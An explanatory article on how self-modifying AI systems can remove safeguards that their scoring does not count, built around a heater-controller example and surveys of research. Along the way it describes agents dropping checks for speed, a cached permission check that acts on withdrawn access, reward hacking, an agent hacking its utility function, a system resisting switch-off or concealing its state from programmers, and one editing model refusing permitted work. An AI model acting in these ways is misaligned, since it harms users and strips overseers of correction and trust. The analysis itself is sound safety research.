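# How self-modifying AI can delete safeguards it does not recognise as essential

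## What it means for a program to delete its own safeguards

A self-modifying program can change its own code, instructions or weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) and then run the changed version. Researchers build such programs because the changes can make them faster, cheaper to run or more accurate. These programs can also remove a safeguard, which is any part whose removal makes harm more likely. A safeguard may be a check, a limit, a log, a stored value or a behaviour that a model acquired in training. A program can delete one simply because neither its description of itself nor its measure of success includes what the part is for.

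One label for this failure is the "Hidden Variable problem", where the hidden variable is the purpose of the deleted part. No published work appears to use the label in this sense, and it is unrelated to hidden variables in physics or statistics. Much of the relevant research goes under the heading of recursive self-improvement, in which a system changes itself and the changed version then makes further changes.

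### The rewrite loop

Most self-modifying programs in current research follow the same loop:

1. The program, or a language model working on it, proposes a rewrite, which is one change to the program.
2. The changed version runs on a set of tasks and receives a score.
3. An acceptance test decides whether to keep the rewrite.
4. The surviving version does the real work and becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

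In their survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) write one round as A(t+1) = R(A(t), F(P(A(t)))). Here A(t) is the whole system in round t, P generates a candidate, F attaches feedback to it, and R decides what goes into the next round. The simplest version of R keeps whichever version, including the current one, scored highest on a fixed set of tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this as the common pattern in *RRSI*. According to Zhou and colleagues, some other systems only check that the new code compiles or fits its interfaces, some weigh performance against cost, and a few have no acceptance test, so new notes go straight into the agent's memory.

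The score that decides the matter is the measured objective. The intended objective is what the designers want, including whatever the score leaves out.

Self-modification can change many parts of a modern AI agent. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the ordinary code and prompts that control when and how the model is called (many papers call it a "harness"). *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists the parts that learning may change as memories, skills (written procedures that the agent loads for certain kinds of task), instructions, scaffold code and model weights. Existing methods can change every part on this list. For example, SEAL has a model write its own training material and then retrains the model on it, GEPA revises an agent's instructions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edits the source code of a coding agent.

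Some of the editable parts are meant to catch mistakes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) counts verifiers, the components that check an agent's work, as part of the mutable scaffold, along with prompts and tools. The rewriting procedure itself can also be editable, as in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), although the scoring and the method for choosing which version to build on stayed fixed in that paper's main experiments.

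Companies already use AI systems to write much of the software from which the next AI systems are built. By May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but adds that no system can yet develop its own successor autonomously. An engineer who reads a proposed deletion may remember why the lines were there, but this protection weakens as the volume of machine-written changes grows.

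### A heater and a two-millisecond check

A hypothetical program controls an electric heater and takes 20 milliseconds (ms) to process each command. It spends 2 ms of that time on a check that refuses to act on an out-of-date sensor reading. The check blocks 1 command in 10,000.

```
on each command:                      # 20 ms in total
    reading = latest_sensor_reading()
    if age(reading) > MAX_AGE:        # 2 ms, true 1 time in 10,000
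        refuse()
    else:
        set_heater(target, reading)
```

These lines don't include the reason for the age test. An engineer would know from experience that a sensor can lose its connection, leaving its last reading in memory while the room keeps warming. A controller that acts on a cold reading from an hour ago keeps the heater on.

Suppose the program now looks for a faster version of itself. An obvious candidate is this one:

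```
on each command:                      # 18 ms in total
    reading = latest_sensor_reading()
    set_heater(target, reading)
```

The two versions do the same thing on 9,999 commands out of 10,000, and the shorter one takes 10% less time. The check looks inefficient because it uses 20 seconds of computing time for every refusal (10,000 × 2 ms). A refusal may even count as a failure, because the heater did not carry out the command. A short test run will probably contain no out-of-date readings, so the shorter version heats the room equally well in testing, responds sooner, and replaces the original.

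Acceptance rules that would favour this deletion exist in published systems. Xia and colleagues first run the unchanged scaffold several times to find out how much its score varies by chance. In their coding experiments the resulting noise band is 3 passes in 178 trials. When a candidate's gain does not exceed the band, it must satisfy

a·ΔS − b·ΔC + c·N > 0

where ΔS is the change in score, ΔC is the relative change in cost, N counts certain kinds of component that no accepted edit had touched before, and a, b and c are fixed weights. For coding tasks they set a to zero, so that a small and possibly accidental gain earns nothing. Put the heater into this formula. The score does not move, the cost changes by −2/20 = −0.10, and N is zero. The left side comes to 0.10·b, which is positive for any positive weight on cost, and the deletion qualifies. It would still have to pass any special checks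 for the domain and beat the other qualifying candidates. Xia and colleagues measured cost in tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and reported no lost safeguard, so the heater result is an inference from their rule and not something they observed.

Their system also lists a component for deletion if edits to it have brought no measured gain over the last four or five rounds. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an agent that discards a skill after it goes unselected for five consecutive iterations. Rules like these tend to remove parts that are rarely needed, which include many safeguards.

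*SkillProx* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule. It removes each section of a skill file in turn, reruns the validation tasks, and considers the section for deletion or shortening only if accuracy rose by more than a small threshold without it. A section whose removal makes no difference stays. The heater check would therefore stay as long as the score measured only temperature, but would again be a candidate for deletion if the score also rewarded speed.

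### Removal without an aim to remove protection

In this failure, a rewrite meant to improve something else, such as speed, removes or disables a safeguard. The rewrite passes the acceptance test, and no step of the loop represents the change as a loss of protection. An unrecognised safeguard is one whose purpose the program does not represent.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a close counterpart of the heater. The researchers started with agent components that correctly check permission before every protected action, and had language models revise them for lower running cost or clearer code. The full safety requirements applied throughout. One typical optimisation stores the result of the permission check and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. This version passed every initial test at lower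 running cost. The researchers then introduced a new kind of permission, which someone further up the chain could withdraw without changing that version number, and the optimised agent kept acting on permission it no longer had.

Of 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe after the change, while the original programs, which asked again each time, all remained correct. The result depended on the editing model. Programs revised by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those revised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. This case differs from the heater because the editing model was separate from the program and the shortcut was harmless until the surroundings changed, whereas the heater loses protection as soon as the deletion happens.

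Deleting a safeguard because the program represents what it does is a different failure from deleting one it does not recognise as essential, even if the resulting code is identical. For example, a controller might delete the age check because the check's refusals kept it from reaching its heating target. The two failures need different remedies. Explaining what the check is for may prevent a program from deleting it unknowingly, but the same explanation would show a program working against the check what to disable.

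Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend. *PRECEPT* gives the example of code that rejects every input and so passes all the security tests. For this reason, the paper's measure gives credit for security only to code that also works. A heater program would be reward hacking if it faked a gain by writing the target temperature into the log from which its score is calculated. Deleting a safeguard differs in that the gain is real. The controller does respond 2 ms sooner, as its designers wished, but nobody counted the loss that came with it. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since both failures arise because the measured objective differs from the intended one.

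The deletion is also not a bug in the usual sense of code that does something other than its author meant. The shorter heater program does exactly what the proposal described. A programmer who compared the two would find no error, and would have to know about disconnected sensors to object. Later versions of a self-modifying program inherit deletions just as they inherit bugs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a study of coding agents that edit their own source, notes that a faulty self-edit can persist in later versions, and gives this as a reason why such systems carry different risks from static models. Later versions of the heater program start from code that contains no trace of the check.

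### Three conditions

Three conditions together make this kind of deletion likely. The first is that the safeguard's purpose is missing from the self-model, the program's own description of its parts and what they are for. There is experimental evidence that knowing the purpose matters. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had AI agents write programs with built-in checks, changed the environment so that the programs failed, and counted how often the checks missed the failures. With standard instructions, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 69% of failures in the video game Seaquest and 95% in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications. When Codex was told that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back to make repairs, the misses fell to 6% and 0%. Checks written by three open-weight models still missed between 84% and 100%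 of failures, so an explanation helps only a system that can turn it into working code. The experiment is indirect evidence about deletion, because the checks were poor from the start and no rewrite deleted them.

The second condition is that the measured objective does not reflect the loss of the safeguard. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a new version was kept only if it performed the task better, and nothing in the loop rewarded reliable checks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, warn more generally that improvement can go off course when evaluation criteria differ from actual objectives. This condition can fail even when the first holds. If the heater's tests included out-of-date readings and took off enough points for acting on them, the acceptance test would reject the shorter program even though its self-model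 contained nothing about sensors.

The third is that the part lowers the score, for instance by taking time to run. A scoring rule that doesn't measure a safeguard's value does not, for that reason alone, favour removing it. Zhou and colleagues describe Ecdysis, a system that keeps a new scaffold only when its overall score is higher than the current one's. They point out that such a rule would reject a useful change to an agent's logging, because better logs help with later repairs but don't change the current score. By the same reasoning, it would reject removing a check that made no difference to the score. Under a rule like this, the heater check becomes vulnerable once its 2 ms count towards the score.

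Designers have good reasons to make a system weigh the resources its parts use. When Xia and colleagues removed their acceptance rules, which include limits on resource use, token use rose by about half and average performance on unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 41.0. Deletion often helps too. In one case that Zheng and colleagues report, trimming a skill file by about 3% raised accuracy from 46% to 54%. A blanket ban on removing parts would rule out gains like these. The drawback of keeping a part can be the time or tokens it uses, the length it adds to a file, or lines that make a program harder to read, as in the permission experiment, where some of the editing models had instructions only to make the code clearer.

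## How a safeguard drops out of a program's model of itself

The idea that a self-modifying program can lose a part because its self-model omits the part's purpose goes back at least to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. The design concerns a "seed AI", a system with full access to its own source code that can understand and improve itself. Because such a system can turn any belief about how it should work into a change in its design, its description of itself and its actual design become more or less interchangeable. Yudkowsky concluded that a feature survives repeated rewriting only if the self-model describes it and the program's current goals justify it. Otherwise it may be "junked as dead code", a programming term for lines that have no effect on a program's results.

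The heater program from the previous section could lose its age check in either way. Suppose its self-model reads "fetch the latest reading, then set the heater". If the program rewrites the controller from that description, perhaps in a faster programming language, the check disappears even though no one proposed deleting it. Now suppose the self-model includes the check, but only as "compares the age of the reading with MAX_AGE". The check would survive the rewrite, but the program could later delete it when removing lines that seem to do no useful work, because the self-model doesn't say what the check is for.

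Yudkowsky summed this up as "Any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable", where a subgoal is something the system pursues for the sake of a further goal. In his example, if someone swaps a fast sorting algorithm for a slower one and erases the system's memory of the original, the system will still end up with a fast algorithm because its goals and knowledge lead it there. But a line of code that makes the system believe the sky is green will not last, because the system will find and correct the error once it can examine its own beliefs. The program would restore a deleted age check only if it could work out for itself that sensors lose their connections and that this matters. Yudkowsky considered a feature safe enough if the system cannot produce it today but will be able to later.

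This is reasoning about a design, not a report of an experiment, although programs that rewrote their own rules, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, already existed. It also assumes that the program reviews all its parts against an explicit set of goals, which most current rewrite loops don't do. In these loops, a part stays by default if no proposal changes it, and an acceptance test that requires a higher score will reject a deletion that doesn't affect the score. Yudkowsky's claim that every feature must correspond to a subgoal "in order to go on existing" is therefore too strong for these systems, where a part with no known purpose lasts until someone or something proposes removing it and the proposal scores well.

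### What a program must know to restore a deleted safeguard

Yudkowsky worked through one safeguard in detail, a rule against hiding actions or internal states from the programmers. One way to enforce it is a readable log of the system's reasoning, kept on storage that the system cannot alter. He asked what a system would have to represent before it would put such protections back after losing them. His list is long, and in condensed form it comes to this:

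1. The programmers have beliefs about the system, which they form from data they can see, such as text on a monitor.
2. Some actions break the link between those data and the truth, either by adding something false or by leaving something out.
3. The programmers are, for now, better judges than the system of what it ought to do, so its present goals may contain mistakes.
4. The programmers can spot such a mistake, plan a correction and carry it out, and the system is better for it. Concealment interrupts this process.
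5. A future version of the system may go badly wrong, even as a result of what the present version knows and wants, and may then try to hide the fact.
6. The programmers may be the ones who are mistaken, in which case concealment would be right, but this is less likely and less disastrous.
7. A future version would attempt concealment in certain ways, and the present version has to foresee them well enough to build a log that will withstand them.

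The sixth item means that the present version has to keep a safeguard that will also block some justified concealment. A future version that has gone wrong may conclude that hiding something is justified. If it could switch off the log whenever it reached that conclusion, the log would fail in most of the cases for which it exists.

A system that represented all this could also work out for itself that it should not disable the interface through which programmers make changes, or present data in a misleading format. Yudkowsky thought that even erasing the whole set of concepts would do only temporary damage, provided they all referred to facts in the outside world that the system could learn again.

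The heater check needs a much shorter list, with only a few facts about disconnected sensors, overheated rooms and what people want. None of these facts is in the code.

A transparency log matters most while the system still cannot represent the log's purpose. Yudkowsky half concedes this in an aside, where he says that an AI mature enough to reinvent the safeguard is probably too smart to make the mistake it guards against. His answer is that the system should at first accept a bare justification, roughly that the feature is a good idea because the programmers say so, and fill in the reasons later. This works if the designers have built the system to give their word some weight. In a present-day rewrite loop, the language model that proposes edits may well respect a comment saying "do not remove", but an acceptance test that only compares scores is unaffected by the comment.

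### Why the self-model has gaps

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise because a real agent is part of the world it acts in. Standard theories of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, like a person playing a video game, and large enough to hold every possible environment in mind. A real agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The environment also contains the agent, so a complete model would have to include itself.

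A program can contain a full description of its own source code. Programmers have long written programs that reproduce their own complete text, and Demski and Garrabrant use the technique in one of their examples. But having the text does not give a program everything that follows from it. They discuss this problem as logical uncertainty: an agent might have an exact description of something and still be unable to work out most of its consequences. The purpose of a safeguard is one such consequence. To identify what the age check is for, the program would have to work out what would go wrong without it, in circumstances it may never have observed.

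Behaviours that a neural network learned in training are even harder to identify than those written in code. They depend on very large numbers of weights, which researchers can only partly interpret.

A self-model must also leave things out to be useful for planning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents need high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms. A high-level description of the heater controller might list the sensor, the target temperature and the command to the heater. A check that acts once in 10,000 commands is easy to omit, because the description predicts the program's behaviour almost perfectly without it.

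Ordinary code makes the problem worse because it records what a program does more reliably than why. The line `if age(reading) > MAX_AGE` gives a condition, and the next line gives the response. If MAX_AGE is 60 seconds, the code may not show whether an engineer measured how fast the room warms up or just guessed. Changing it to 3,600 seconds could remove about as much protection as deleting the check, but would look like a harmless adjustment. A comment could give the reason, but it has no effect when the program runs, so no ordinary test fails when someone deletes it or it goes out of date. Often the reason survives only in an incident report or an engineer's memory.

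Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying AI should treat each line of its own code as evidence that some programmer thought the line was a good idea. This evidence is weak, but a program should consider it before deleting the line.

### Chesterton's fence

The English writer G. K. Chesterton turned the same thought into a rule in his book *The Thing* (1929). He imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. Chesterton replied that the reformer should first find out why the fence is there, and might then be allowed to remove it. Someone put the fence up, presumably for a reason.

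A rewrite loop of the kind that deletes the heater check works the other way round, because a part with no visible use becomes a candidate for removal. The difference is easy to write down. Let p be the probability that a part has a protective purpose which the program has not discovered, and let L be the expected loss from removing the part if it does. Deletion then makes sense only if

saving > p·L

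A program that cannot represent an undiscovered purpose behaves as if p, the probability that a safeguard has one, were zero, so any saving is enough to justify deleting the safeguard. At a million commands a year, deleting the age check saves about 33 minutes of computing a year. Even a 1% chance that the check prevents one house fire a year would outweigh that saving many times over.

In its strict form, Chesterton's rule forbids removing something until someone has found its purpose, however large the saving. The rule suits a fence better than a program that has been rewriting itself for months. Some of the program's lines will have come from earlier machine proposals that happened to score well, perhaps by luck, and may have no purpose to find. A program that followed the rule strictly could never remove them.

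The rule can also fail if the explanation is wrong. A program might decide that the age check exists to save electricity, observe that electricity is cheap, and delete the check after recording a clear justification. Yudkowsky warned designers that they can rationalise almost anything, and language models can certainly produce a plausible reason for a line of code. Somebody has to check the explanation against the facts about sensors and rooms.

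### Would a capable program protect its safeguards?

The main objection is that a sufficiently capable program would be more careful when modifying itself. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to model their own operation, improve themselves, make their goals explicit and protect their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how desirable each outcome is.

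In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, Omohundro argues that a change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. If a change subtly altered its goals, the system would spend its whole future working for something it does not now want. For example, an agent that loves books could end up burning them. The system therefore has good reason to study itself closely before it edits anything.

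If this is right, a capable heater program would at least examine the age check before deleting it. But the argument only gives the program a reason to keep what serves its goal. The check qualifies if the goal includes keeping the room from overheating. If the goal is only to reach the target temperature quickly, the check does nothing for it, and the 2 ms it takes count against keeping it.

Omohundro's talk hints at how a careful program could still lose protection. He expected early systems to hold their goals implicitly in an algorithm and to write them out explicitly later. A system could easily mistake a limit that its designers included for safety as a detail of the algorithm, and leave it out of the explicit version. He also listed exceptions to goal preservation, including that a system whose utility function takes up a lot of storage might delete the portions it believes it will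 never use. He thought this unlikely to matter much, but the portions that deal with rare emergencies are the most likely to look unused, and deleting them would resemble deleting the heater check.

Omohundro also predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. The example shows that a system's drive to protect its goals can work directly against safeguards that people have put in place, such as an off switch, although a system that disabled the switch for this reason would not be deleting an unrecognised safeguard.

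### Three ways to value a self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter put the goal-preservation argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails. At each time step t in their model, an agent chooses an action and the policy π(t+1), or rule for selecting actions, that it will run at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. A utility function u scores each history of actions and observations from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later scores count for less.

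The agent's behaviour then depends on how it calculates Q, the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas, which look like this in simplified notation:

```
hedonistic:  Q = E[ u(t+1) + γ·V(π)      ]
ignorant:    Q = E[ u(t)   + γ·V(π)      ]
realistic:   Q = E[ u(t)   + γ·V(π(t+1)) ]
```

E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs, and V is the value of everything that comes later under the policy in brackets.

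A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a utility function that always returns 1, which gives it the maximum possible value of 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, uses it to install this utility function, and no longer needs to win at chess.

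An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes in itself. Every possible self-modification therefore looks as good to it as any other, or as no change at all, so it may damage itself by accident. This is the closest the model comes to describing an unrecognised safeguard. The resemblance is only partial, because the heater program fails to recognise why acting on every reading matters, even though it may correctly predict that its new version will do so.

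A realistic agent predicts how its changed self would act and scores the result with its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will also be optimal under the original utility function. Of the three value functions, only the realistic one makes self-modification harmless.

"Harmless" here means that the agent loses nothing according to its first utility function. An assumption of the model is that this function captures what people want. In the heater example, whether a realistic agent with accurate foresight keeps the check depends on what the function includes. If it rewards only a correct temperature and a quick response, the agent foresees that the version without the check will respond 2 ms sooner, and prefers that version. If the function also counts overheating, the agent weighs the harm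 against the delay. The check takes 20 seconds of computing for each out-of-date reading it blocks, so the agent will keep it if acting on one such reading is worse, by its own measure, than 20 seconds of delay.

An agent in this model also cannot value a check for its own sake, because Everitt and colleagues assume that its utility depends on what it does and observes in the world, not on which modifications it has made. They considered penalising self-modification itself, but their result makes a penalty unnecessary, and some modifications are useful, such as those that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. They add that it may be hard to write a utility function that allows only the useful ones. The shorter heater program also saves computing time and leaves behaviour essentially the same on 9,999 commands out of 10,000.

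The guarantee also covers only the course of action the agent actually follows. A later policy may behave badly in situations the agent could reach only through actions it never takes. Some safeguards exist for those situations, such as a cut-off that refuses any command to heat the room above 30 °C. An agent that is certain it will never issue such a command would estimate that it loses nothing by dropping the cut-off, but the cut-off protects the people in the room if the agent is wrong.

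Everitt and colleagues name two useful features that a realistic agent might remove from itself. One is exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries actions that look inferior to avoid getting stuck with false beliefs about the world. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. The other is value learning, in which an agent improves its idea of the goal as it gathers experience. If the designers implement this by letting the utility function change over time, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. Both features guard against mistakes in the agent's present beliefs or goals, but the agent uses those same beliefs and goals to judge whether to keep them. This seems to be the strongest evidence against the idea that a rational program would protect its own safeguards, because it applies to the best-behaved agent in the model.

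The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is a large assumption for any real program. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing it an important next step. Formal proof can only partly replace the assumption, because the Löbian obstacle limits how far a reasoning system can prove that an equally powerful successor is trustworthy.

### Would it avoid rewriting itself at all?

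In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) takes the objection further and argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. A more capable successor might have different goals and would be better at achieving them, so it would threaten the original AI for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people.

Copying the original's training objective would not remove the danger, because a system can learn a goal that only resembles that objective. In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paper clips comes to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure. Salib also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were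 scarce. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although it needed only half of them.

To hold back, an AI must be able to understand this risk, which requires some awareness of its own goals and the insight that a more capable system could have conflicting ones. Whether it holds back also depends on when it learns to improve itself and to align the improved version with its own goals. An AI that can already align its successors does not face this risk and improves itself as far as it can. Salib thinks it more likely that an AI will understand the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and learn alignment last, because the other two abilities depend partly on understanding the risk. The AI would then wait to improve itself until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly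 human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

Even if this were true, it would protect few safeguards. The AI would resist changes that give its successor different goals, but deleting the age check leaves the heater program's goal unchanged. Salib regards making an AI run faster on better hardware as a fairly low-risk improvement. A program that reasoned as he describes could refuse to be retrained and still accept the deletion that saves 2 ms.

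His argument also leaves out many of the systems at issue here. In a footnote he excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI if those tools have no basic model of their own goals. He also excludes improvement driven purely by outside selection, because "self-improvement" usually refers to something more deliberate in the literature on AI risk. A rewrite loop that keeps whichever version scores highest can run even if the program has no model of its own goals.

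Practice so far does not suggest much reluctance either. Willison (2026), a programmer and AI blogger, notes that coding agents took off within OpenAI during 2026, including in its research team. This does not refute Salib, who predicts what AIs would do if the choice were theirs. But it does mean that designers cannot count on an AI's caution to slow the rewriting down.

In a shorter version of the paper, Salib doubts that an AI could notice its values drifting in time to stop, unless it had learned to interpret its own internal workings. After the drift, the changed AI would want to keep its new values. Similarly, the shortened heater program has no goal that would lead it to put back the safeguard it lost.

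### How far better inference would help

Many safeguards protect against common problems, such as out-of-date data, missing permissions or division by zero. A current language model reading the heater code would probably guess the age check's purpose from the variable names. As models improve, they should recognise more of these safeguards, and fewer will be deleted because nobody understood them.

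In the previous section's experiments, Codex could use the purpose of its checks when Cao and colleagues explained it, but did not act on that purpose unprompted. The permission shortcut that Zhang and colleagues studied failed only after its surroundings changed. To understand a safeguard well enough to shorten it safely, a program may therefore have to anticipate circumstances that do not exist yet.

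Even a more intelligent program cannot infer the purpose of some safeguards from the code. For example, an engineer might add a check because one supplier's sensors failed one winter, and record the reason only in an email. In such cases, people need to write the reason down where the rewriting program will read it, and preferably add a test that reproduces the original fault.

Understanding a purpose also does not give a program a reason to serve it. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that an AI which truly wanted to be friendly would correct its own surface errors, so that each gain in intelligence made it safer. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, is more pessimistic about AIs in general. Its page *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* says that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, but argues that they need not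 want the changes people would like. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier one applies only to an AI that already has the right goal.

Better inference solves only part of the problem. It can save a safeguard if the program can discover the reason for it and the program's goal or acceptance test gives that reason some weight. A more capable heater program might correctly label the age check "prevents heating on old readings". But if the acceptance test measured only temperature and response time, the program would still adopt the 18 ms version, which lacks the check.

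## When the measure of success does not count the safeguard

The heater program scores higher without the age check because the check takes time. The same pressure exists wherever improving the things a score measures takes time, memory or some other resource. An optimiser can take that resource from anything the score leaves out without lowering the score.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). If a system can change n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

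At least three variables matter in the heater controller: how close the room is to its target temperature, how fast the controller responds, and what share of out-of-date readings it blocks. The score depends only on the first two. Checking every other reading would save an average of 1 ms per command and halve the share blocked. If saving that millisecond raises the score, saving another raises it further, so the program gains most by removing the check entirely, which cuts the share blocked from 100% to 0%.

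### A model of the trade-off

Russell offered no proof, and his "often" leaves open when the effect occurs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out. They describe the world by L attributes, each of which is a number that a person would like to be higher. The model has these parts:

- The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises.
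- Resources are limited. A state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of what is available.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The designer gives the machine a proxy utility, which plays the part of the measured objective and depends on only J attributes, where J is less than L.

The machine then changes the world gradually and pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

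Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, and the machine could use them to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

In the heater example, processing time is scarce, and the measure of success does not count protection against out-of-date readings. At the lowest level of protection, the controller blocks none of them.

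The theorem does not specify how much the person loses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the loss with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers want ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the system starts there, no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The proxy is highest when those two are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. Reaching that point raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers true utility from 20 to 14.1. In the paper's own version, which starts from a different state, utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

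The loss grows as the floors get lower, and the main theorem gives the conditions under which it has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising any such incomplete proxy will eventually take utility below u if an unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or takes utility below u.

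A state is acceptable here if its utility is at least u. Compactness guarantees that some acceptable state has the highest proxy score among acceptable states. From that state, the machine can still lower an unmentioned attribute slightly and raise a measured one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so it is unacceptable. A machine that keeps raising the proxy score towards its maximum must therefore eventually leave the set of acceptable states.

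The condition tends to hold where returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that one more unit of resource would bring if the machine spent it there:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so it is high for scarce attributes. Once revenue has reached 7 and well-being has dropped to 1, shifting a little more from well-being to revenue makes people lose about seven times as much as they gain, although the proxy still improves.

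The first theorem is enough for the heater example. The share of readings blocked cannot fall below 0%, and the damage from one controller is limited, though it could be as serious as a house fire.

### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two remedies and a combination of them. One remedy is to make the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else has changed. It is difficult to get a machine to preserve things that nobody has listed, and impact penalties are an attempt to do this approximately.

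A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, objected that holding things constant may not be desirable. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy does not mention its height, the machine would have to keep cutting the tree back. The remedy suits a world in which only the machine causes change. A heater program that had to hold constant the share of readings it refuses would keep its age check. But if it had to hold constant the number of readings it refuses per day, it would have to start refusing good readings whenever the sensor became more reliable.

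The other remedy is to let people watch the results and replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a machine might destroy a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which never lowers an attribute except to raise a measured one. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in it are then guaranteed to benefit the person. People must still be able to update the proxy, and must do so before the machine moves too far.

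Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and the machine holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state. But choosing attributes by sensitivity requires knowing the true utility function. The same reviewer pointed out that designers who knew this function could use it as the objective instead of a proxy.

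Updating also depends on people noticing that the check is gone. At a million commands a year, the heater would get an out-of-date reading about every 3.7 days. A program that adopted one rewrite an hour would make nearly 90 more changes before the missing check first mattered, and even then there might be no visible harm.

### How a rare trigger escapes the tests

The 10% gain in speed from deleting the check shows up in every test. The loss can show up only in a test with an out-of-date reading. If the test commands are a random sample of real ones, the chance that 500 of them include no such reading is

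0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95

So about 95% of test runs of this length contain no evidence about what the check does. It takes about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one out-of-date reading. For the heater, that is only 10 minutes of computing, but a single test of an AI agent may take several minutes. If an event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each trial, there would be about a 98% chance that it never occurred in the 178 trials that Xia and colleagues used in their coding experiments.

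Even a test that triggers the check may not prevent its removal. One wrong command in 30,000 lowers the success rate by about 0.003 percentage points, and a 10% gain in speed can easily outweigh that in an average score. The acceptance test would have to reject a change for that single failure. It would also need an independent thermometer, because the disconnected sensor will report a cold room even as the room overheats.

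The deletion saves 20,000 ms (20 seconds) of delay for every missed trigger, so it is a net loss if a missed trigger does more harm than that delay. The score does not count this harm. If one missed trigger in 10,000 starts a fire that does $200,000 of damage, the average missed trigger costs $20. Few people would pay $20 to have their heater respond 2 ms sooner 10,000 times.

More generally, if a check takes time c and triggers with probability q, it is worth keeping only if the harm it prevents each time it triggers is worse than a delay of c/q. A tester needs about 3/q random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it trigger at least once. For a 2-millisecond check that triggers once in a million commands, the break-even harm is about 33 minutes of delay, and the number of tests is about 3 million. A rare trigger can therefore be a good reason to delete a check that prevents only minor harm.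 But the number of tests needed does not fall when the harm is greater, so random testing is worst at protecting the checks that prevent rare disasters.

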